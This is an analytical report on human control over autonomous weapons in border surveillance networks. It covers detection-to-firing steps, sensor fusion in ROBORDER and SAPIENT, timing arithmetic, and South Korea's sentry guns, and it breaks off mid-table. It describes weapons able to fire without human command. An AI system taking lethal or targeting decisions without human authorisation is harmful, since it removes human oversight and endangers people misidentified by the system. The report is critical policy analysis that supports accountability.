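# Human control over autonomous weapons in networked border surveillance systems

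## From detection to firing: the steps and the places for a human decision

A networked border surveillance system connects sensors on towers, vehicles and aircraft to a control centre, where operators see the network's detections and control its sensors and any weapons. These systems appeal mainly because borders are long, patrols are few and cameras can watch continuously. Some networks have no weapons, while others include an effector, the military term for whatever acts on a target, such as a gun, an armed drone, a jammer or a laser. South Korea and Israel developed sentry guns for border security, finishing their first models in 2006 and 2007. These fixed guns detect and follow targets with their own sensors.

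Before such a gun fires, software may already have selected which of the things moving near the fence an operator sees, and labelled each one. Public argument tends to concern the last step, when either a human or a machine pulls the trigger.

### One person approaching a fence

Take a person walking towards a border fence at night, 300 metres out.

The first step is detection, when a radar echo or a patch of heat in a camera image crosses a threshold and the software registers that something is there. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this as a fairly unsophisticated function in which the machine looks for movement, or for living things where nobody should be. Humans have little say at this point because they made their decisions earlier, when they placed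 the sensors and set the threshold. A low threshold causes false alarms, such as alerts for deer, while with a high one the system misses people who crawl.

Next the software classifies the detection as a person, an animal or a vehicle. The traditional method compares the signal with stored templates, and sentry guns have relied mainly on heat and motion patterns. Bad weather and a cluttered background sharply increase the rate of false detections. An operator with a camera can overrule the label, but only if the object appears on a screen.

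The network then keeps a track, its running estimate of where the object is, how it moves and what it is. Tracks break when a person walks behind a wall, and when two people cross paths, the software may swap their tracks. An operator can correct or delete a track, but will probably do so only when something looks odd.

Hand-off means passing the track from one sensor to another, to an operator or to a weapon. A radar on one tower directs a camera on the next, the picture goes to the control centre, and the coordinates may go on to a gun. Any label the software has given the track is passed on as well. If the first tower's software has marked the walker as armed and the gun's operator receives only a dot and that label, the operator has the software's judgement but not the evidence for it. The remedy is to ask for another look, which takes time.

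A system can correctly classify a soldier, a smuggler, a farmer and a lost child as "a person" without identifying which of them it has detected. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that sentry guns could not tell a civilian from a soldier, and that the best computer vision could recognise running but not why somebody ran. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, and it can help identify a uniform or a rifle. It helps less with purpose, because a man cutting a fence and a man mending it look much alike in a thermal image. A human can contribute most here, by using local knowledge, checking a second camera or calling the nearest patrol.

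A warning may follow. A loudspeaker can play a recording, or an operator can speak through it, try another language and watch what the person does. The warning works only if somebody waits for the person to respond.

The decision to fire falls under the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when, against whom and on whose authority its members may fire. A machine might only keep the gun aimed at the target while a human decides. In an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets after activation without further human action, the machine can also carry out this step. After a shot, an operator can stop the next burst and can redirect some missiles in flight, but cannot recall a bullet.

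Review is the last step. It depends on records, and it can change thresholds, training, orders, or whether the system stays in service, but only for future operations. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. For a border network, the auditable data ought to include detections that the software discarded, because a recording of the operator's screen will not show a bystander whom the software never displayed.

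### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control come from a typology that Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, published in 2012. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires at each target only on a human's command. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon can fire by itself and no human supervises it in real time. A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon system, as the Pentagon's directive expressly states.

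If the operator hesitates or their screen freezes, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop can. Human control therefore also depends on lost-link behaviour, the programmed response of a robot or weapon when contact with its operator fails. If a supervised gun can still fire after the link drops, the human is out of the loop, even though nobody chose that. Designers can prevent this by making the weapon shut down when communication fails. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that published details of Israel's Trophy, which shoots down anti-tank missiles, suggest it does this when mounted on an uncrewed vehicle.

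The hardware does not always determine the arrangement. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, offers all three as settings.

Official usage is looser than these definitions. The Pentagon revised the US targeting doctrine in April 2026. In it, the Pentagon describes current practice as human in the loop and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, depending on which decisions count as critical. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision.

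### Why the labels are too coarse

All three labels describe the firing step, but most of the steps come before it. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target, even when software finds, tracks and identifies the candidates, alerts the operator to them and times the shot. Suppose forty things move near a fence in one night and the software displays three. The operator can reject a false alarm among the three, but can't tell from the screen whether the software made a mistake about the other thirty-seven, such as missing a family walking behind the man in the picture. The operator presses the button but depends on the software to choose which movements to display.

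Volume makes this worse. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026) describes Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that analyses drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Humans validate the targets, and the piece raises the question of when tired analysts start to rubber-stamp targets they cannot re-examine. The worry is fair, but the risk depends on staffing as well as volume. At five minutes each, 12,000 checks take 1,000 hours, a week's work for 25 people on 40-hour weeks. An army can assign that many people if it chooses to. A border force could choose instead to assign one operator to twenty towers, and both would report having a human in the loop.

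The labels also don't specify how much a single approval covers. According to the US treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on 19 November 2026 that no major military operation should proceed on an AI's decision alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed that the US government has not explained whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander must confirm each strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the approval still covers each tank that the swarm then finds. The equivalent at a border fence is an order that covers anyone who passes a certain post on a given night, issued by a human who has not seen the person it will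 kill.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, picks targets and directs weapons is itself an autonomous weapon system, whatever it runs on. This definition suits border networks better than one centred on the gun. It would exclude a tower that only raises alarms, because the tower engages nothing. But if the same tower's tracks were sent to a gun that can fire without an operator's command, its software would become part of the weapon system.

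### What a real decision needs

Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* (2026), on the same US-Chinese understanding, notes that an officer's approval can become a formality if the officer lacks the time or independent information to review the system's recommendation. It adds that control includes being able to refuse the recommendation or cancel the operation. If we add authority, human control has four conditions: information, time, authority, and the ability to refuse or stop.

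The operator needs information besides the machine's own conclusion, such as live video or a second sensor. Without it, the operator can only agree or guess, and is more likely to agree because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The commander who can order the shot may also know less than the operator, hearing only a ten-word summary by radio while the operator sees the walker's face. To refuse, a person needs a working control and orders that permit its use. On the equipment side, the Pentagon's directive covers interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions off.

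Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a good decision. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Boulanin and Verbruggen recount that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and expecting an attack, believed that a combat aircraft was descending on them. The correct information was available and they had the authority to hold fire, but they had very little time.

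### The time budget

Time is the only condition we can check with simple arithmetic. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover 300 metres, and a drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 80 seconds to cover 2 kilometres. The durations below are illustrative assumptions, and real ones will vary with staffing and equipment.

| Step | Assumed time | Left for the walker (of 200 s) | Left for the drone (of 80 s) |
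|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects and classifies | 5 s | 195 s | 75 s |
| Operator notices and opens the alert | 20 s | 175 s | 55 s |
| Operator turns a camera and identifies | 30 s | 145 s | 25 s |
| Commander gives authority | 40 s | 105 s | 15 s too late |
| Operator warns and waits for a response | 60 s | 45 s | not applicable |

The procedure leaves 45 seconds to spare with the walker but takes too long for the drone, even without a warning. If ten drones arrive together, one operator has eight seconds for each.

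A force can gain time by detecting people earlier. If a sensor picks up the walker at 3 kilometres instead of 300 metres, the time available rises to 2,000 seconds, more than half an hour. The force can also delegate authority in advance, which saves the 40 seconds but means the commander no longer reviews the particular case. The consequences of running out of time matter more. The walker will have reached a fence, where a patrol can still meet him, whereas the drone may already have exploded. A person with a rifle is an exception among walkers because he can do harm from 300 metres away, so the time he would take to walk to the fence matters little.

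### Why states accept more automation against drones

Speed is the oldest reason for letting weapons fire by themselves. The British Rapier air defence system took six seconds from detection to missile launch, and the systems that protect tanks from incoming missiles react in fractions of a second. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing weapons with an autonomous firing mode were mostly defensive, with that mode reserved for attacks too fast for a human response. For the same reason, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone does not need a human to approve each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass drone attack, requiring approval for every shot can cause more deaths than it prevents.

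Recognizing a target is also easier when it is an incoming object rather than a person. The Phalanx, a US gun that defends ships, measures whether an object is approaching, whether its path will hit the defended point, and how fast it is moving. Whether a person at a fence is a lawful target depends on who he is and what he intends, and he may surrender. A mistaken shot at an uncrewed drone also destroys a machine rather than killing a person, although debris and stray rounds can still hit people, and the supposed drone may turn out to be an aircraft with people in it.

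US rules reflect the distinction. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, exempted supervised autonomous weapons from special senior review when they defended crewed sites or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version limits the equivalent exemption to targeting equipment, and extends it to networked defence in which the weapon is away from the installation. Both versions require senior officials to approve autonomous weapons that target people, but neither bans them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered another update, but the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

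Meanwhile, the pressure for speed is growing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, but does not change the rules on operational use. On a border, a turret bought to shoot at drones can often also aim at the ground, where only a software setting and a set of orders keep it from firing at people by itself.

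### Three kinds of network

An unarmed surveillance network detects something, identifies it, and then sends people. A mistake means a wasted patrol or a missed crossing, and it can send out armed guards who expect something that is not there. The guards still see the situation for themselves before anyone fires.

In networks with remotely fired weapons, such as Israel's guns on the Gaza fence, an operator uses cameras and a data link to aim and fire. These systems keep a human in the loop by design, so the important questions are what the operator sees, how long the operator has to decide and who may forbid firing.

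Networks whose weapons can fire on their own form a separate group, even when their owners require a human command for every shot. Changing a setting can remove that requirement, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

In a 2017 count of 154 military systems with some automation in targeting, Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish from public sources whether 31 of them, a fifth of the total, could fire by themselves. In another 50, a human made the decision to engage, while 49 could engage without an operator's direct involvement. Most of those 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. The remaining 24 were unarmed or, in one case, of unknown status.

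## How robots, drones and towers share detections: ROBORDER and SAPIENT

When a drone and a ground robot each report a person near a fence, there may be one person or two. In a network, software usually decides which, and the operator sees only the result. Two designs have enough public documentation for outsiders to follow this process. ROBORDER, a European research project that ran from 2017 to 2021, put drones, ground robots, boats and fixed sensors, all unarmed, under one control centre. SAPIENT is an interface that the British Ministry of Defence developed for connecting sensors from different makers. Border forces could use it to build a network, and it can also connect effectors.

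### ROBORDER and its field trials

ROBORDER cost €8.9 million, of which the EU paid €8 million, according to *ROBORDER*, a critical profile by AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. CERTH, a Greek research centre, coordinated the project. *Public Final Activity Report* (Vrochidis, Kompatsiaris and colleagues, 2021) lists partners including the Hungarian police, the Romanian border police, Portugal's National Guard, the Greek defence ministry, a Bulgarian military research institute and a NATO maritime research centre. Universities and manufacturers supplied the radars, vehicles and software.

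Before ROBORDER, an EU project called TALOS (Transportable Autonomous Patrol for Land Border Surveillance) developed prototype unmanned surveillance vehicles for land borders, but not an operating network. *Pushing out the frontiers of robotics*, an article on the EU's research portal, CORDIS, argues for such vehicles on grounds of cost, because conventional protection needs both installations along the whole length of a frontier and human patrols. ROBORDER seems to have shared TALOS's purpose more than its software, since Vrochidis and colleagues name two other EU projects, NOPTILUS and RAWFIE, as the basis for the program that coordinated ROBORDER's vehicles.

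That program and all the others exchanged data through a message bus, a central channel where each component publishes its data and the others take what they need. The partners had planned to use cloud computing but rejected it as a security risk. Instead, they put the software on a single physical server, which communicated with the vehicles by local radio without the internet.

A detection went through several programs before it reached the operator. The drone or robot sent its video and position to the server, where one program searched the video for 13 classes of object, another followed each object from frame to frame, and a third looked for suspicious activity. A knowledge base then added context and applied rules, which could flag, for instance, a vehicle in a high-risk area at an unusual hour. The resulting alert could give the object's status and speed, the time and place, a predicted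 risk and a computed severity. Vrochidis and colleagues' list of the alert's contents does not include which sensor made the detection or how confident the software was, and an operator would need both to check a severity score.

The partners tried the system in four countries. At Santa Cruz in Portugal, in November 2020, they tested pollution detection, using dye in place of oil. The land-border trial, at Stara Zagora in Bulgaria in June 2021, used three drones and a ground robot. Its scenarios included a van, a drone flying across the border, and ten people on foot who split into two groups of five. A sea trial with the Greek navy followed a week later. In July a radar network in the Italian port of Livorno, with two of its three radar heads in place, tracked a cooperating speedboat.

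Vrochidis and colleagues report that the video software tracked objects with more than 90% accuracy across the frames in which they appeared. They give only "limited estimates" of 75% or more for recognising activities, and say that an accurate figure would need more scenarios. The delay between receiving a video frame and processing it stayed below two seconds. In a separate stress test, the software handled more than 100 frames per second but performed less well with many objects spread over several video streams.

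These figures mostly concern following something within one camera's view. Matching a drone's detection with a ground robot's is harder, and the project made less progress on it. The partners first built a module that merged thermal and ordinary images of the same scene. The camera set-ups did not allow them to use it as planned, so they switched to combining satellite positioning with motion sensors, which gives a better estimate of the vehicle's own position. This helps because a drone that misjudges its own position also misjudges the position of everyone it sees, but it doesn't show whether the drone and the robot have seen the same person. The partners tested this module only on recorded missions and rated it 5 on the EU's nine-step scale of technological readiness, against 7 for the whole platform.

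Other parts of the trials did not go as planned. The ground robot meant to carry and recharge a small drone could not be used in the Bulgarian demonstration because its brakes failed. Covid restrictions prevented border officers from evaluating the new virtual-reality interface, so experts assessed it remotely.

Vrochidis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trials met all expectations. But AlgorithmWatch quotes a consolidated report on the project, made public after an access request, which found that "the demonstrations fall short of achieving their intended outcome" of validating the platform and its modules. The report's verdict is easier to believe, because the partners were judging their own work and their own account describes few scenarios, cooperative targets and several components that they could test only offline or not at all. ROBORDER showed that very different machines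 could feed one control centre for a week at a time, but not how often the resulting picture was right.

### SAPIENT's messages

In ROBORDER, the vehicles sent video to a server for analysis. In SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology), each sensor analyses its own data and sends a short summary to a fusion node, the software that combines the summaries. sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) explains that the sensors can also select automatically where to look and when to zoom in. Sending summaries instead of video saves a great deal of bandwidth, but the control centre gets the pictures only if it asks for them.

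*SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) sets out the messages in detail. A free British standard, BSI Flex 335, has since replaced that version.

The radar first registers by sending a message with details of what it can detect, how accurate it is, which modes it has and which tasks it will accept. It must wait for an acknowledgement before it sends anything else. After that, it reports its status regularly, ideally at least once a minute. If 60 seconds pass with no status or detection message, the network closes the connection.

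**Detection.** When the radar detects the walker, it sends its own identifier, the time, a number for the object and a location. It may also send the position error, a confidence level, a classification, a speed and a link to an image. A sensor that cannot follow an object gives it a new number at each detection, so the fusion node can receive a single walker as a dozen different objects. Marshall and colleagues expect a parked vehicle to merge into the background eventually, at which point the sensor reports it as lost from view. The same might happen to a person lying motionless in the grass.

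The fusion node merges the detections into tracks and sends instructions, called tasks, back to the sensors. It can request a snapshot, tell a sensor to ignore a region, or make a sensor adjust its thresholds because it raises too many false alarms. For hand-off, the important task is the cross-cue, which tells a second sensor that another has found something at a location and instructs it to confirm the object, follow it and classify what it is doing. The second sensor accepts the task or rejects it with a reason. The fusion node generates most tasks without an operator.

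When the fusion node classifies something as needing human attention, it shows an alert on the operator's screen, and the operator may be able to respond. Sensors can also raise alerts, for example to request permission for a detailed scan. The fusion node can grant or refuse such requests itself.

The same messages can task an effector, such as a jammer. Marshall and colleagues allow an operator to override the fusion node in cases such as effector control, where "a man-in-the-loop may be necessary". Because they write "may", whoever builds the system decides whether to require an operator. A jammer could comply with the interface whether or not it waits for an operator's command, so a buyer cannot tell from a manufacturer's claim of SAPIENT compliance whether a human is in the loop.

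The choice matters more as the interface spreads. The British government's guidance page *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing* describes SAPIENT as the defence ministry's standard for counter-drone systems and lists border control among its possible uses. NATO plans to base a recommendation for counter-drone systems on SAPIENT. Slides from Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, describe an interoperability trial with 17 sensing or effector systems and 7 control systems. With that many machines on one network, a person is likely to show up on several of them at once.

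### One person or two

Rescue teams face the same problem. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes several drones searching a river for a drowning person. If two drones detect someone at the same time, they compare images and estimated coordinates to decide whether they have found the same person. In a canyon, where satellite signals are weak, a human may have to help decide. If the drones mistake two victims for one, the second could get no help. The same mistake at a border could attach a suspicion about one person to another.

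The comparison of coordinates takes only a little arithmetic. Say a drone reports a person with a position error of 15 metres, and a ground robot reports a person with an error of 5 metres. Both figures are standard deviations in each horizontal direction, and we assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If both machines saw one person at the same moment, the difference between their reports would have a standard deviation of

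√(15² + 5²) ≈ 15.8 metres.

Two reports of the same person would lie at least 12 metres apart about three times in four, so a 12-metre gap between the two reports is unremarkable. They would lie at least 60 metres apart only about once in 1,300 cases, so with a gap that large the software should keep two separate tracks. A designer willing to wrongly split one true pair in a hundred would set the limit for merging reports at 48 metres.

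However, a 12-metre gap only shows that the reports could describe one person. Two people walking 12 metres apart would often produce the same reports. In the Bulgarian scenario, where ten people walk together, a 48-metre limit would allow almost anyone in the group to be matched with anyone else. Software can narrow down the matches by comparing speed, direction and appearance, and by finding the set of pairings that fits best overall. A 12-metre gap probably means one person on an empty hillside at three in the morning, but it is very weak evidence beside a busy track, where many people are close together.

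Once the software has decided on a match, it combines the two positions and gives the more precise report more weight. The weights are proportional to 1/15² and 1/5², which works out at 10% for the drone and 90% for the robot. The error of the combined position is

1 / √(1/15² + 1/5²) ≈ 4.7 metres.

This is hardly better than the robot's 5 metres. The drone is useful mainly because it can see behind the wall, where the robot loses sight of the walker.

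The formula does not account for the distance between the two detections. If the software wrongly merges two people who are 12 metres apart, it puts a single symbol about a metre from the person the robot detected, removes the one the drone detected from the map, and still gives an error of 4.7 metres. The operator sees one person instead of two, with a position that appears more precise than either machine reported.

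Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. If one drone report reaches the control centre by two routes and the software treats it as two independent sightings, the stated error falls from 15 metres to 10.6, although no new information has arrived. More links in a network create more opportunities for double counting, so it also matters for large schemes such as the data network NATO plans for its eastern border.

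### Twenty seconds late

So far both reports have described the same moment. Now suppose the drone detects the walker, labels him "possibly armed" and loses contact, so its report arrives 20 seconds late. By then he has walked 30 metres east at 1.5 metres per second, and a farmer has stopped 5 metres east of the spot the drone marked. The ground robot now reports two people, 5 and 30 metres from that spot. Which of them did the drone label "possibly armed"?

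If either is equally likely beforehand, the answer depends on how the software treats the age of the drone's report:

| Treatment of the 20-second-old report | Better match | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| As if it were fresh | Farmer | 5.8 to 1 |
| With an extra 30 m of error for movement in an unknown direction | Farmer | 1.5 to 1 |
| Moved 30 m east, from the walker's last known speed and direction | Walker | 3.5 to 1 |

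Software that ignores the delay picks the wrong man with some confidence. If it allows for unknown movement, it can barely separate the two, which reflects the real uncertainty and is a good reason to ask a human to look. Projecting the walker's path forward gives the right answer here, but it would have failed if he had stopped or turned back.

The error gets worse at the next hand-off. A tower camera turns to the old coordinates and shows the operator a man standing almost exactly where the alert reported one. This looks like confirmation, although the video shows only that somebody is there. If the farmer is holding a spade, the operator may mistake it for a weapon in a grainy thermal image. Live video, normally the best protection against a machine's mistake, here shows the operator the wrong person.

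Delays of this length are common. The time budget in the previous section allowed an operator twenty seconds to notice and open an alert. A person walks only 3 metres in the two seconds that ROBORDER's engineers measured for video processing, so speeding up the software further would gain little if alerts then wait in a queue. A SAPIENT sensor may send nothing for 60 seconds before the network drops it, and in that time a person walks 90 metres. Wrong clocks are harder to notice because they make an old report look new. Marshall and colleagues therefore require all devices to synchronise with a central time server and want detection times accurate to a fraction of a second.

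### What a merged track should still show

Merging detections saves an operator from having to attend to ten overlapping alerts about one walker, and ROBORDER's map display grouped overlapping alerts for much the same reason. According to the British government's guidance, combining different kinds of sensor also makes a system more resistant to deception and false alarms. But an operator who sees only the merged track may not be able to tell where each detection came from, how high the sensor's confidence level was, or how old the detection is.

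The drone's software might label the walker "armed" with 60% confidence from far away, while the ground robot's software labels him "person" with 95% confidence and detects no weapon. Merging these detections carelessly would produce a high-confidence report of an armed person seen by two sensors. Both sensors detected a person, but only the drone's supports the label "armed", and only with 60% confidence.

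A display for operators who may call in armed guards, let alone fire, should therefore keep the original reports behind every merged symbol, including each sensor's label, its confidence score and the image it used. SAPIENT makes this possible because a detection can include a link to an image and the fusion node can request a new snapshot. However, sensor makers can leave the optional fields empty, so buyers should require them. The display should also show when sensors disagree, instead of averaging their results, and let the operator split a track that the software has wrongly merged.

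A report's age should be visible without a click. The simplest method is an error circle that grows until a new report arrives. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026), a design for drones and a ground robot watching a coast, goes further by giving every observation a time, a source, a confidence level and an expiry time. On a border, the expiry time could depend on how far off the position may be. If a camera must point within 10 metres of a walker to avoid picking up somebody else, his reported position is usable for less than seven seconds. After that, the network should find him again before handing him off. The expired report should stay in the records because investigators may need to establish how the camera came to point at the farmer.

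### Human rights objections and the projects' replies

A person whom the network confuses with somebody else may never find out. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders and their risks* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius et al., 2024) reviews the automated systems that European states use or test at their borders, including drone surveillance. It groups the risks under three sets of rights: privacy and data protection, non-discrimination, and a fair trial with effective remedies. Merged tracks most directly affect the right to a remedy. Someone guards stop because of a wrong match can hardly challenge the decision if the system kept only the final alert.

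AlgorithmWatch quotes the ROBORDER partners' aim of a fully autonomous system in which humans "contribute only for inspection and supervision purposes", and asks whether a human would still be meaningfully involved. The question would become much more serious if someone later connected the network to a weapon. AlgorithmWatch also doubts the partners' claim that the technology is purely civilian, and its *No Access to Border Tech* calls for the EU to publish the reasoning behind such classifications.

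The partners reply in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's own summary, that the system should protect lives on land and at sea, improve search and rescue, and help to detect pollution as well as crime. They also point to an updated ethics plan covering recruitment, informed consent, data protection and privacy, in line with EU and national law. Recruitment and consent mostly concern the volunteers in the trials. A finished system would monitor migrants, smugglers and local residents, and nobody would ask for their consent.

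The project's external ethics adviser thought the partners had handled the ethical issues properly, but said time and resources had allowed only a limited review. The adviser also wanted the partners to specify any automated decisions or profiling and make them transparent to the operator. According to another assessment obtained by AlgorithmWatch, the partners had only partially dealt with the ethical issues, and the implications of the surveillance and profiling technology itself needed to be evaluated.

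The partners have answered the complaint about secrecy least well. AlgorithmWatch's *Automation on the Move* reports that the EU's research agency at first refused to release even the method for evaluating the system's performance, citing public security, and that it blacked out the details of the demonstrations. CORDIS's *autonomous swarm of heterogeneous RObots for BORDER surveillance* lists twelve public documents, but not the evaluation reports. There are fair reasons to hide a sensor's blind spots from smugglers, but it is much harder to justify hiding from the public how often the system mistook two people for one or raised an alert when nobody was there. The partners also deliberately limited publicity because they feared that people would wrongly see ROBORDER as a threat to privacy.

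REACTION, a border surveillance project coordinated by the Greek migration ministry, now uses results from ROBORDER. Greek authorities intend to connect REACTION to the police station at Evros, on the land border with Turkey, and to migrant reception centres. AlgorithmWatch and the German television programme ZDF Magazin Royale asked CERTH, which works on both projects, which parts of ROBORDER it was reusing, but did not get an answer.

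## South Korea's sentry guns: SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II

SAPIENT does not specify whether a weapon has to wait for an operator, but the designers of South Korea's two sentry guns, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II, had to decide this from the start. Both guns came out of plans to guard the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip about 4 kilometres wide and 250 kilometres long that has separated the two Koreas since the 1953 armistice.

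### A robot to replace the guard

The South Korean government began funding the SGR-A1 in 2003. Samsung Techwin, an arms maker now called Hanwha Aerospace, developed it with Korea University, and the Commerce Ministry presented it to the press in September 2006. The commerce minister said it could replace soldiers in front-line units, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*. Farivar (2006) reported in *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* that the government expected to buy 1,000 of the guns at $200,000 each for the border and the coast.

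The gun finds people with low-light cameras and with heat and motion detectors. Kumagai's *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (2007) describes how its pattern-recognition software distinguishes humans from animals. Reported detection ranges differ. The ministry gave 2 kilometres by day and 1 kilometre at night. Velez-Green's *The South Korean Sentry* (2015), an essay written at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives about 3.2 and 1.6 kilometres, and the Tribune-Review's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* (2013) gives 4 kilometres. These ranges mean little without a false-alarm rate, which the army does not appear to have published.

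The ministry also said that the robot could identify an enemy through a password at up to 10 metres, according to Redmond Magazine's *S. Korea Unveils Armed Robot Guards* (2006). That range suits a patrol returning to its own post, but the password cannot be used to identify somebody 800 metres away, and a defector from the North would not know it even at close range.

Challenging anyone farther away depends on the operator. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the gun alerts a control centre, where an operator takes over, uses the gun's cameras and audio equipment to warn the person, watches the reaction and decides whether to fire. Each gun reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander. The software can also recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, although a wounded person may be unable to raise them.

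Two people can manage this procedure if the intruder is alone and on foot. Velez-Green puts the range of the SGR-A1's light machine gun at 800 metres. If the gun detects a person at the ministry's night-time detection range, and that person walks at 1.5 metres per second, they come within firing range a little over two minutes later and need almost nine more minutes to reach the gun.

### Where the army tried it

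StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that South Korea halted plans to replace guards with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test that ended in autumn 2007, because the sensors failed to detect people crossing. This is weak evidence, since StrategyPage, a military news site, does not name the robot model or cite a source.

In June 2010 the army began a trial of the SGR-A1 at a guard post in the central sector of the DMZ, according to Army Technology, which cited the South Korean news agency Yonhap. If the operator could not identify the threat over the audio and video link, he could order the robot to fire its machine gun or a grenade launcher. If those were the actual orders, they are worrying, because failing to identify someone does not establish that he is an enemy, and a broken microphone would have the same effect as a refusal to answer.

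The army planned to put the guns at posts along the whole zone if the trial succeeded. However, Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that South Korea had never fielded either sentry gun in the DMZ, because the armistice prohibits weapons there. They report that the army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that it was already retired. But the armistice has not kept weapons out of the zone, since guard posts on both sides had machine guns in 2020 and fired them at each other. In 2013 Samsung Techwin told the Tribune-Review that it still planned to deploy armed robots in the zone, and a military spokesman refused to discuss how the army was using them. A trial at one or a few posts, with no general deployment afterwards, would fit most of the evidence.

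### Can the SGR-A1 fire by itself?

The best-known evidence that the SGR-A1 can fire autonomously is one sentence in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) wrote that a soldier can fire the gun manually or the robot can fire it in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". They gave no source for this, or for an earlier remark that the South Korean system can fire autonomously.

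In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a human should make the ultimate decision about shooting, "not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make that decision. But an engineer could say the same about a gun without an automatic mode, to explain why he had left that mode out.

Velez-Green also lists a roboticist, a Red Cross journal and several news organisations that reported an autonomous function, but does not say that any of them examined the gun or questioned its engineers. Some may have simply repeated the 2008 study, so the number of reports may not be strong evidence.

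Samsung's denials began before that study. In 2007 the company told *Popular Science* that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Velez-Green quotes both statements. In 2013 a Samsung Techwin director told the Tribune-Review that somebody has to turn on a trigger or put in a key, though he worked in Latin America, where the company used unarmed versions. The South Korean military spokesman said a soldier must decide whether to fire.

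Samsung had a motive to deny that the gun had an automatic mode. South Korea had received bad press over killer robots, and Velez-Green argues that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to such a mode. Samsung's denial is weak evidence because the company would have issued it either way. In a photo caption, Human Rights Watch (2012) calls the gun a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon and says that the gun fires "if a human grants the command". This is slightly stronger evidence, because the organisation campaigns against such weapons and would have had reason to point out an automatic mode.

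We can therefore be fairly confident that the intended procedure required a person to give the command to fire. We don't know whether the gun could fire without that command, which determines whether it was an autonomous weapon system under the definition used here. The answer depends largely on how Samsung's key worked. If the key physically closed the firing circuit, software alone could not have fired the gun. If the software only checked whether someone had turned the key, a new version could have skipped the check. An independent inspector with access to the wiring and code could find out, but such an inspection is unlikely because the weapon has been retired.

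### Super aEgis II: automatic first, three modes later

There is much less doubt that the Super aEgis II can fire autonomously. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*, a specification listing, includes "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among the turret's features. Its maker, the South Korean company DODAAM, completed it in 2010. The turret normally carries a 12.7-millimetre machine gun and can detect a person at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night.

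DODAAM originally designed the gun to run every step by itself. It would detect a person, question and warn them through a speech interface, and then fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen recount that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM revised the system to offer three modes:

| Mode | Who can start the shot | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Only the operator | Enters a password to unlock firing, then gives a manual command |
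| Human on the loop | The gun | Watches and can override it |
| Human out of the loop | The gun | Nothing in real time |

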